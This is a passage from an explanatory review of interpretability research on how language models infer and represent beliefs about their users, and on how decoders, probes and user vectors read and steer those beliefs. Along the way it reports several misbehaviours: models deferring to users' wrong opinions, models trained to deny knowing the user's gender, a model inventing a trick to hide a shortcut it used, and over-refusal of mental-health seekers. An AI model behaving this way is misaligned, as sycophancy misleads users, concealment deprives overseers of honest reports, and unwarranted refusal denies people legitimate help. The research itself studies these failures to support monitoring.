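A second model might be able to work out what a chatbot is assuming about its user even when no neutral copy of the conversation exists. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, which they call a decoder, in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. It takes the activations a chatbot computed while reading the user's message, plus a plain-English question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and writes an answer. A decoder can answer questions about attributes its training never covered, whereas TalkTuner needed a separate probe for every attribute.

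### Revealed belief

A decoder has to learn from examples with correct answers. Here the correct answer is what the chatbot believes about the user, so the user's actual nationality is the wrong label if the chatbot has misjudged it. Choi and colleagues therefore use the chatbot's revealed belief, which they define by its answers to follow-up questions. They extend the conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driver's license. If the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

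GPT-4.1-mini judges which value of the attribute each answer assumes, if any. It sees the options in several random orders and gives each one a probability. With N answers and m orders, the revealed probability of a value a is the average

p(a) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ p_judge(a | answer i, order j)

The revealed belief A(x) is the value with the highest average. Suppose someone asks what to wear to a wedding, and the judge gives "female" an average of 0.9 for one answer and 0.7 for another. Then p(female) = 0.8, and the revealed belief is "female" regardless of who asked.

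Â(h) is the decoder's answer from activations h, and h′ is an edited version of h. Three measures describe how good the decoder is, and each is the share of cases in which its equation holds.

| Measure | What it tests | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the decoder's answer match the chatbot's belief? | Â(h) = A(x) |
| Control | After an edit aimed at value a′, does the chatbot behave as if the user had a′? | A(x; h′) = a′ |
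| Decoder-control alignment | After an edit, does the decoder's answer still match the chatbot's behaviour? | A(x; h′) = Â(h′) |

An edit that doesn't change the chatbot's behaviour fails the control test but can still pass the alignment test, provided the decoder's answer doesn't change either. Choi and colleagues aim only to predict behaviour. They accept that a decoder could do well on all three tests without finding the chatbot's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined.

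### Keeping only the cases where the belief shows

The training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, such as marital status and how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a system prompt that reveals a value with a user question whose answer depends on it. In one example, the system prompt includes the detail that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

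The researchers ran each pair through Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and kept it only if the revealed belief was the intended value a and

p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

The baseline comes from asking the same question with an empty system prompt. It matters because models have defaults, such as assuming users are American. In the wedding example, the pair would be kept if the baseline were 0.6 but removed if it were 0.85, because the model would have leaned towards "female" even more strongly before it had any information.

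The filter kept only 20% of about 399,000 pairs for the 8B model and 26% of about 422,000 for the 70B model. The second condition is still lenient, because each probability is based on just two answers and a rise slightly above 0.01 could easily be chance. Decoders trained without the filter are generally worse at reading beliefs, though part of the difference may be because the filter also removes badly written examples.

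### Training the decoder

Choi and colleagues used LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced for answering open-ended questions about activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its input is a row of question marks, one for each token of the user's message, followed by the question. While the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers overwrite its activations with the ones they saved from the chatbot. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the decoder's answers match the revealed beliefs. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the examples again and wrote the questions and answers, almost half a million of them for the 8B decoder.

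The saved activations come only from the user's message, because those from the system prompt would reveal the answer. A question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so the decoder can succeed only if the chatbot has carried that information from the system prompt into its activations for the question.

The researchers kept six of the 80 attributes out of training, including gender, age group and religion, to test whether the decoder could handle new ones. They also trained versions on all 80.

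### What it read in real conversations

PRISM is a collection of real chatbot conversations with users who also filled in a demographic survey. It is a much harder test than SynthSys because people give few clues about themselves, and the follow-up question can easily influence the model's answer more than those clues do. For instance, when asked for a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character female.

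Choi and colleagues found only two requests that worked, one for an imaginary Wikipedia summary box about the user and one for an imaginary obituary. Both worked only for gender and only on the 8B model. The researchers kept only the conversations in which both requests produced the same gender, so the result for revealed belief on real data also excludes users about whom the model was inconsistent.

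The decoder matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, but how good that is depends on how evenly those beliefs were split between male and female. If Llama took 70% of these users for men, a decoder that always answered "male" would match its belief 70% of the time.

For the 70B model, the researchers had only the users' true gender to compare with. The decoder scored 0.47, while asking the model directly scored 0.26 with an open question and 0.06 with a multiple-choice question. If men and women were about equally common, always answering "male" would have scored higher than all three. A score of 0.06 is far lower than guessing would produce, so the model was probably avoiding the question or choosing an option such as "non-binary". The low scores from asking reflect how the model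 responds to the question more than what it had inferred about the user.

Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model directly what it believes about its user may become less reliable as models become more capable. Their evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from two models in one family, but Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that direct questions missed inferences a probe could detect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports a similar gap in Llama 3.2 3B, which encoded the user's age but was poor at acknowledging it.

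Directly asking the model is often good enough for less sensitive attributes. The researchers also tested the decoders on SelfDescribe, a set of model-written self-descriptions that hint at someone's gender, country, occupation or religion, for example by mentioning that they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew. For every attribute except gender, directly asking the 8B model worked better than using the decoder that had not trained on the six held-out attributes.

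### Why true labels are the wrong target

Researchers usually train probes on users' actual attributes, as Chen and colleagues did with the role-players' assigned traits. On PRISM, the decoder predicted Llama's revealed belief better than a probe trained on users' true gender did, even though only the probe had trained on PRISM conversations.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women talk to a chatbot, and the chatbot mistakes 20 of the men for women because they ask about cooking. Training on true labels penalizes a probe for classifying those 20 as women, so the probe learns to use any other trace of their gender in the activations, including traces the chatbot doesn't use. A probe that does this perfectly classifies all 100 users correctly but matches the chatbot's belief for only 80.

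The PRISM comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the decoder had other advantages. It read the user's whole last message, while the probe read only the five tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. The decoder that beat the probe had also trained on SynthSys examples about gender. A cleaner test would compare two otherwise identical probes, one trained on true labels and the other on revealed beliefs. Choi and colleagues trained both kinds, but they base their conclusion on the decoder outperforming the probe trained on true labels.

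### Steering through the decoder

Unlike a probe, a decoder has no single direction to steer along, but researchers can calculate how a small change to each number in the activations would affect the probability of a particular answer. These rates of change make up the gradient.

Suppose the researchers want Llama to treat a Swiss user as Lebanese. GPT-5.1 writes ten questions with the desired answers, such as "Lebanon" for the country where the assistant thinks the user lives. The researchers then leave the weights of both models alone and change the activations in small steps:

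h ← h + η ∇ log p_decoder(answer | question, h)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to h, and η sets the step size. They took 20 steps with η = 0.003, using Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales each step. They then put the edited activations back into Llama and generated text with it.

If a linear probe replaced the decoder, the gradient of log p would be (1 − p)w, so every step would point along w and the method would become ordinary steering. A decoder's gradient can point in different directions for different conversations. This makes the method more flexible, but it may also find a change that alters the decoder's answer without altering Llama's representation of the user.

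### Good at reading, bad at steering

Choi and colleagues tested this with two main decoder designs. One read only layer 15, near the middle of the 8B model, and the other read the residual stream at every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading beliefs.

The two decoders performed very differently at steering. Steering with the all-layer decoder switched its own answer almost immediately, and Llama's behaviour followed more gradually. Control was good for most pairs of values. Alignment was good for gender but weaker for country, occupation and religion. Steering with the single-layer decoder switched its answer just as readily, but Llama's behaviour often changed little.

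One possible reason is that Llama attends to the user's message at every layer when it generates each new word. An edit at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers intact, so the original information about the user is still available there. The all-layer edit also changes far more numbers, so it may simply be a stronger intervention.

A third design makes both explanations doubtful. It read the keys and values at every layer, which are the vectors through which later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones, so editing them should change what Llama retrieves. This decoder read beliefs about as well as the others, but it steered no better than the single-layer one. Access to every layer is evidently not enough to improve steering, and the study does not identify the cause.

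Changing the training data also affected reading and steering differently. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions read SelfDescribe almost perfectly but was much worse at steering. One trained on unfiltered SynthSys data read less accurately but steered just as well. Reading accuracy doesn't predict steering, so anyone who wants to correct a chatbot's belief through a decoder has to test steering separately.

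These tests were also narrow, because they used at most ten self-descriptions for each pair of values and measured behaviour through the imaginary Wikipedia box. Even if the box now lists Lebanon, Llama might not give different advice about taxes or travel. The researchers computed the alignment score by multiplying the decoder's probabilities by Llama's, so the score drops when both are uncertain, even if they agree exactly.

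### Turning up the "France" neurons

Gradient steering is a biased test of the decoder because it is designed to change the decoder's answer. Choi and colleagues therefore also edited Llama without using the decoder. They traced which neurons most influenced the country in the Wikipedia box, then hand-picked 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

They raised these neurons while Llama read the user's self-description, setting them to between 10% and 90% of a value that the neuron would exceed about once in ten million tokens of web text. As they turned up the France neurons, Llama became more likely to write "France" in the box, and the decoder's answer tracked this change fairly closely. The decoder had never trained on edits of this kind. Llama and the decoder also agreed well for many of the other pairs of original and target country.

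This time the single-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one, which makes sense because it only had to read the result of the edit. Its success also means that the effect of these neurons was visible at layer 15, so a lack of relevant information there did not cause its failure at steering.

The experiment is good evidence that the decoder responds to something Llama uses, but weaker evidence that this is a belief about the user. Neurons that put "France" in the box might represent France only as a topic, and a decoder asked about the user's country could still answer "France". One could test this by increasing these neurons' activation while the user describes a French neighbour, then asking about the user and the neighbour separately.

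### Reading a belief or rereading the message

The decoder is a large language model, and nobody can easily follow how it gets from activations to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such a decoder may reconstruct the original text and infer its answer from that. The risk is greater here because the decoder began as a copy of Llama. If it recovered the mention of kimchi stew and made its own guess about the writer, it would probably make the same guess as Llama. Its answer would then match the revealed belief even though it had not read that belief from the activations.

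Decoders can recover some of the prompt's text. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoders were much better at revealing the shortcut. But one LatentQA response stated that the question had supplied the answer and gave it as 104693, which looks more like reading the message than reading Llama's reasoning.

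A text baseline of the kind Garg recommends would help, with the same copy of Llama trained on the same questions but given the text of the user's message instead of the activations. It should do badly on SynthSys, where the calorie question contains no clue about exercise, but it might do as well as the decoder on SelfDescribe. Asking Llama directly comes close to this baseline, but any refusals to answer lower the score.

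The best evidence against the rereading explanation comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. They trained decoders on about a million varied examples, then applied them to versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it. The gender was not in the prompt, so the decoder could not have found it by reconstructing the text. It still recovered the gender more accurately than any other method in the comparison that looks inside the model. However, training had fixed these models' assumption in advance, so the test doesn't show that a decoder can detect an inference the model draws from a particular conversation.

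*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes decoders' blind spots for particular concepts, where the activations may contain information that the decoder's answer omits. The PRISM figures for gender come only from conversations in which Llama revealed a consistent belief, so they don't measure how often the decoder would report a belief when Llama had none, which would be a false alarm for a monitor. Transluce, the non-profit lab behind the study, has released both single-layer and all-layer decoders, so other researchers could measure that rate.

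### Tracing an answer to a few concepts

Huang and colleagues tried to make the decoder less opaque by restricting its input. In their *predictive concept decoder*, an encoder learns a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 most active for each token. The decoder answers questions from these alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its selection to the answer.

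The researchers first trained both parts together to predict web text from Llama's activations, then trained the decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes, leaving out gender and age for testing. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder answered questions about gender and age about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder given the full activations. A version with a fixed dictionary from a standard sparse autoencoder did poorly.

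An auditor can then look at the concepts behind an answer. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and another for "Luis". These plausibly reflect a belief that the user is male, and they don't come from the user's words. However, an auditor who saw only the two names might not guess what they meant.

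The concepts can be too vague to settle a doubtful case. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a supporting concept in 48 of 50 cases. The concept's automatically generated description covers legal contexts, but also full stops and references to future events, so finding it is weak evidence that legal liability motivated Llama's refusals.

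### The user who was "really" Russian

All these decoders need someone to ask the right question, and they are sensitive to its wording. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own question-answering decoders by about ten percentage points in either direction. A leading question can also prompt a plausible guess.

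In the researchers' main method, one model describes an activation in words without being asked a question about it, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train the two models together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Nothing in this training refers to users, but the descriptions often included a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it, and this became more common as training went on.

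The researchers used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions had referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It had apparently fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and they hardly ever mentioned the others.

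The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. Training on these pairs would reward a model for guessing a user's native language from tiny cues. Probably no one would have thought to ask a decoder whether the model believed that this user was Russian.

The descriptions also include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no independent record of what a model believes about its user. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token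 of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

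## A compact user vector, and refusals that depend on it

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two matrices instead of the large language model that Choi and colleagues used as a decoder. The method, Belief Self-Distillation, compresses a model's assumptions about its user into a vector of 128 numbers. Researchers can read this vector with linear probes, or edit it and write it back into the model.

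### Two copies of one model

To record what the model assumes about each user, the researchers ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes after a conversation and save the probability it gives each option. Five attributes are demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight include the user's emotional state, trust in AI and intent (benign or adversarial). The order of the options can affect the answer, so the researchers ask about each attribute at least four times, with the options rotated each time, and average the probabilities.

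They then take two copies of the model and keep the weights of both fixed. The *teacher* reads the conversation. The *student* sees only a question about the user, such as whether they went to university. A matrix A turns the teacher's activation at the last token into the user vector v, and a matrix B adds v to the student's activation:

v = A h(teacher)

h′(student) = h(student) + B v

Here h has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. Training adjusts A and B until the student, which never sees the conversation, gives the same answers as the model gave after reading it. The loss is

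L = average of Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

where bₖ is the saved probability of option k, b̂ₖ is the student's probability, and the average runs over conversations and attributes. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the saved belief is 0.8 for "university" and 0.2 for "school". A student that answers 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.19, and one that answers 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.03.

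All the student's information about this particular user must pass through v. A low loss therefore requires A to extract the right information and B to put it where the student's later layers will use it. TalkTuner's probes had no such requirement, because they were trained only to predict labels.

The training data combined about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, with about 31,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The researchers added the adversarial prompts because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats.

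### Reading and steering with 128 numbers

The table compares the user vector with the full activations. Reading scores are macro-F1 for probes that predict the model's most likely answer about the user. The other columns show how often steering flipped that answer, for example from male to female.

| Model | Reading: full activations | Reading: user vector | Flipped: user vector | Flipped: ordinary steering | Flipped: random directions |
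|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Probes on the user vector score at most 0.04 lower than probes on the full activations, which are 32 times larger. Probes on random vectors scored 0.32. There is little reason to use the vector for monitoring alone, since the full activations are already available and score slightly higher. Holmov and colleagues did not report a text baseline of the kind Garg recommends.

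The vector helps with steering. For each of 86 pairs of values, the researchers took the difference between the average user vectors of the two groups and wrote it into the model through B. Ordinary steering used the difference between the average full activations. The researchers tried the same range of strengths for every method and reported the best result for each. The trained B did better than a random matrix of the same shape on 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. The result therefore depends on where in the activations the edit goes, and training found a better place than chance would.

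The comparison still favours the user vector, because B was trained to change the model's answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question that the test used. A flip can also reflect a small change in probability, because the researchers included conversations in which the leading answer was only five percentage points ahead of the next one. In Llama, the average change in probability was 0.31. The researchers show that edits can also change the main character of a story or a film recommendation, but these are single examples and don't measure how often ordinary answers change.

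### From stated cues to natural conversations

Many earlier experiments trained probes on users who state who they are. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes work on natural conversations. They wrote four statements for each value of each attribute, such as "I don't have much money" for a low income, and put them before unrelated tasks, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. They trained one set of probes on these examples and another on natural conversations, then tested each set on both kinds of text. The scores are macro-F1, and guessing would give about 0.34.

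| Model | Trained on stated cues, tested on stated cues | Trained on stated cues, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on stated cues | Trained on natural conversations, tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 mean very little, because the test used new tasks but the same four statements, so a probe could succeed by recognising a sentence from training. On natural conversations, these probes did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.65 or 0.66, compared with 0.91 or 0.92 for probes trained on natural conversations. AUC doesn't depend on a probe's threshold, so adjusting the threshold would not have improved these scores.

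This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a monitor on sentences like "I'm a woman" and run it on real chats. It also weakens the evidence from Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes, which were trained on short introductions, although Holmov and colleagues tested an imitation of that method, not the original probes. The problem applies less directly to TalkTuner, whose probes were trained on whole role-played conversations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did transfer from stated identities to names and jobs, but those cues came in short sentences written for the test, which may resemble explicit statements much more than natural conversation does.

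However, the labels for the natural conversations are the model's answers to direct questions, not the users' real attributes or the model's behaviour towards them. Most people who ask for help with a spreadsheet reveal nothing about their income, but the model still has to pick an option. A probe trained on natural conversations can learn which option the model picks when it has no evidence, whereas a probe trained on stated cues has no such cases in its training data. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from poor labels, especially as direct questions can fail to reveal inferences that probes detect. One could test which probe is more useful by checking which better predicts changes in the model's ordinary advice.

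Other work supports the view that stated cues are a poor substitute for natural ones. Weeber and colleagues found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) asked people to check attributes that a system had extracted from conversations. They rejected or were unsure about a much larger share of the attributes when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic.

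### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations are very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the overall mean vector is 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A value of 0.9 means the shared direction accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of a vector's squared length, leaving about a fifth specific to the user.

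In all three models, Holmov and colleagues' probes classified the mean vector as a user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only "benign" had high confidence (0.98). The researchers attribute this default to the ordinary conversations in WildChat, but that explanation is incomplete because more than half of the training texts were adversarial prompts. The default may also not match how the models represent most users, since a probe can classify an average vector differently from most of the vectors in the average.

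A default like this makes single readings hard to interpret. If a monitor reads "male" for someone who has only asked about a spreadsheet, the model may have inferred the user's gender from the message, or it may still be at its default for lack of evidence. A reading that shifts away from the default during the conversation is better evidence of an inference.

The models also partly agreed on how users differ from this default. Holmov and colleagues compared the vectors using CKA, which is high when two models represent the same pairs of conversations as similar. CKA averaged 0.75 across pairs of models, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations. They then fitted a single rotation and scaling to convert one model's vectors into another's, and tested it on conversations where the two models had different beliefs. After the conversion, the second model's probe returned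 the first model's belief in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

Part of this agreement could come from the texts, because ordinary chats and adversarial prompts are easy to tell apart. Any two competent models would probably place them in separate groups, which alone would raise CKA. The researchers could check this by repeating the comparison only on WildChat. Even if the texts don't explain the agreement, a conversion that carries over the right belief about half the time is too unreliable for moving a monitor from one model to another.

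### When one assumption changes, others follow

On average, steering one attribute in Llama also flipped 37% of the answers about the other 12. Some of these changes are reasonable, because a hostile user is more likely than others to be angry. But someone who corrects a chatbot's guess about their gender would not want it to revise its guesses about their education and politics.

Overlapping directions are one likely cause. If v and w both have length 1, a push of α along v also moves the activation by α(v·w) along w. With v·w = 0.8, a push of 5 along v moves it by 4 along w. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which steered models towards different human values, reports overlaps of 0.7 to 0.85 between some directions. In those cases, a push along one direction also moves the activation 70% to 85% as far along the other, even before later layers process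 it.

A second push can cancel the spillover, but it also weakens the intended change, and this loss grows with the overlap between v and w. In the example, cancelling the movement of 4 along w takes a push of −4 along w, which also moves the activation by −3.2 along v, leaving only 1.8 of the original 5.

### Four attributes on nearly one axis

The overlap was greatest among four attributes that sound quite different: the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for its errors, and manner towards it. Holmov and colleagues calculated a direction for each, such as from adversarial to benign and from sceptical to trusting. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.91. At that overlap, cancelling the spillover would remove 83% of the intended push.

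A cosine of 0.91 is unlikely to be due to chance, although high cosines are less surprising when activations vary along few dimensions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at the last token before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can have cosines of 0.41 to 0.51 by chance. The user vectors occupy a different space and need their own baseline, but 0.91 is far above this range.

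The mixture of training texts is a more plausible explanation. If the model judges the writers of adversarial prompts to be hostile, sceptical and intolerant of errors, all four directions will largely measure the difference between an adversarial prompt and an ordinary chat. Calculating the directions from WildChat alone would show whether the model also merges these attributes for ordinary users.

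A reading labelled "intent" may measure something broader. A user who distrusts the chatbot and complains about its mistakes could get a high "adversarial" reading without planning any harm. People already report being misjudged this way. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users who had sought mental-health support from chatbots said they were refused as if their intentions were risky, and some felt insulted or watched.

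### Inferred intent and refusal

A user vector's position along the intent direction predicts refusal well. On 390 questions that chatbots are supposed to refuse, it predicted whether Llama would refuse with an AUC of 0.94 and 88% accuracy. Editing the inferred intent while keeping the request the same also changes refusal rates, so the link is more than a correlation.

The prediction alone doesn't show that the model is judging the person, because a more dangerous question is more likely to trigger a refusal and also makes the user look more adversarial. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group requests by how harmful they are. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the instruction, activations group requests by whether the model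 will refuse. An "intent" score could reflect either. A fairer test would present the same request from users with different apparent intentions and check whether the score still predicts which of them the model refuses.

Behavioural evidence suggests that the user's identity matters too. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that frontier models can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise certain users.

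*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model relies on user claims it cannot check. It separated this judgement about the user from refusal by holding the task fixed. Each of its 2,000 conversations comes with a trusting reply and a distrustful one, and both help the user. In one conversation, a volunteer wants to overwrite a shared code repository and mentions having told the others to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives the command, while the distrustful reply gives a safer version that works only if nobody else has added changes.

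The directions Lasnier and colleagues learned from these pairs were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with average cosines below 0.02 in all three models they compared. This suggests that a model's trust in its user can be separate from its tendency to refuse, at least when the training examples separate the two. But a low cosine is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. They also learned one trust direction for the user's message and another for the model's reply, and the cosines between these were only −0.06 to 0.17, although both made replies more trusting.

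### Directions or subspaces

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes users by their knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs, each divided into subcategories. It found that user personas occupy low-dimensional subspaces, meaning sets of several directions, rather than one generic user direction. Positions along directions within these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse individual prompts.

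This seems to conflict with the finding that the four attributes fall on nearly one axis, but the difference may come from the categories. Belief Self-Distillation gives intent only two values, and the difference between two averages is always a single direction. Suppose instead that three kinds of user ask about poisons, with averages at (0, 0) for a worried parent, (1, 0) for a novelist and (0, 1) for a poisoner. These averages span a plane. A method that compares only the parent with the poisoner finds the vertical direction, along which the novelist has the same value as the parent. If the method grouped the other two users as "suspicious", it would find a diagonal direction that cannot distinguish the novelist from the poisoner.

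A "low-dimensional" representation can still have several directions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied the personas that a model itself can adopt, using several hundred roles, and found that it took 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variation. If user personas are similarly varied, a monitor that reduces intent to one number will give some harmless users and some dangerous ones the same score, and no threshold will separate them.

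## What the user believes, and whether the user's claimed status counts

A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" states a belief and also puts the letter B in the model's context. If the model then answers B, it may have represented the user's belief and deferred to it. It may instead have treated the statement as evidence, as it would the same claim in a textbook. Or the mention of B alone may have made B more likely as the next word. A monitor that reads the user model could detect deference, but might detect nothing unusual in the other two cases.

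These explanations make different predictions. If the model defers to the user, the same claim should have less effect when it comes from somebody else. If the model treats the claim as evidence, the effect should grow with the reliability of whoever makes it. If a mention alone is enough to sway the model, it should be more likely to pick an option that has been named, even when nobody endorses it.

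### What a character believes and what is true

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used false-belief stories to look for representations of another person's beliefs. Psychologists use these stories to test whether children understand that others can be mistaken. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each version ends with a statement about the pitcher, labeled separately for whether Noor believes it and whether it is true.

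| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Noor believes it | It is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The researchers trained linear probes on Mistral 7B's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

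Steering these heads towards "the character believes this" changed little. Steering them towards the last row of the table, where the character believes something false, worked better. That direction came from a probe trained to distinguish all four rows. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. In DeepSeek 7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering apparently made DeepSeek favour the outdated belief whether or not the character still held it.

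The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 already got both versions right 97% of the time without steering. Later work has tested how far its conclusions hold. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same kind of probe to models that also process images and reports repeating the test on a second dataset. Rewording the prompt is a bigger problem for the conclusions. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of what others believe change with prompt variations that should not matter, while representations of what is true are fairly stable.

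Garg did not compute a text baseline for characters' beliefs, but the design of the stories partly makes up for this. Neither "sees" nor "almond" alone predicts Noor's belief, because each goes with "yes" in half of the rows. A linear classifier that only adds up word counts should therefore fail, so the heads that succeeded must have combined the two facts.

Combining them may not require anything specific to minds, however. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that middle-layer heads in Qwen2.5 14B track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Heads in later layers then retrieve the answer. The model uses the same mechanism for false photographs, such as a picture of a room taken before somebody moved the furniture. Because photographs don't have beliefs, these heads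 are not specialised for beliefs, although the model may have others that are.

A user also differs from a story character such as Noor. The story spells out what Noor saw, but a user may state a belief without explaining it. Unlike Noor, the user will read the answer and may be pleased or annoyed by it. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether their probes work on the beliefs of the person typing, so their results don't establish that a model represents those beliefs.

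### How a wrong opinion changes the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when the user states a wrong opinion. They put sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters each chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models could not have answered anyway, where guessing would match the user a quarter of the time.

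To find where the preference changes, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion into word scores to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives a score l for each option, as if the model had stopped there. They rescaled the scores so that the least favoured option gets 0 and the most favoured gets 1:

DS(x) = (l(x) − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

If A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 5, 3 and 1, A's rescaled score is 0.25 and B's is 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct option nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. They separated at around layers 16 to 19, and from about layer 19 the user's option dominated. The correct option never gained a strong lead when the user's opinion was present, although the paper's title suggests that the opinion overrides an answer the model has already reached.

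Wang and colleagues also copied activations between runs with and without the opinion. Adding the opinion's activation to a neutral run raised agreement to 47%, and the reverse swap cut it by 36%. They chose layer 32 because the output probabilities differed most there, although elsewhere they report that the difference peaks at around layer 23. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so the swap replaces the finished answer and provides little evidence about what produced it.

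Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, put a hint suggesting a wrong answer after the question, and concluded that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations. They trained probes on questions without hints to identify the letter of the correct answer. When a hint changed Gemma 2 9B's answer, the probes' accuracy in late layers fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

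"Erases" is probably too strong. When a model gets a question right, the letter it is about to write is also the correct one, so the probe may have learned to detect the upcoming answer. The probe would then fail whenever the answer changed, even if the model still had the knowledge. In one example, Gemma correctly described the changes in a diabetic patient's urine, then picked an option that contradicted its reasoning.

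### "I am a professor" and "a professor thinks"

Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's claimed expertise has a negligible effect because models do not encode it. They had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts and state opinions, then attributed the same opinions to a third person ("they believe"). The table shows how often the four instruction-tuned models agreed with the wrong opinion.

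| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
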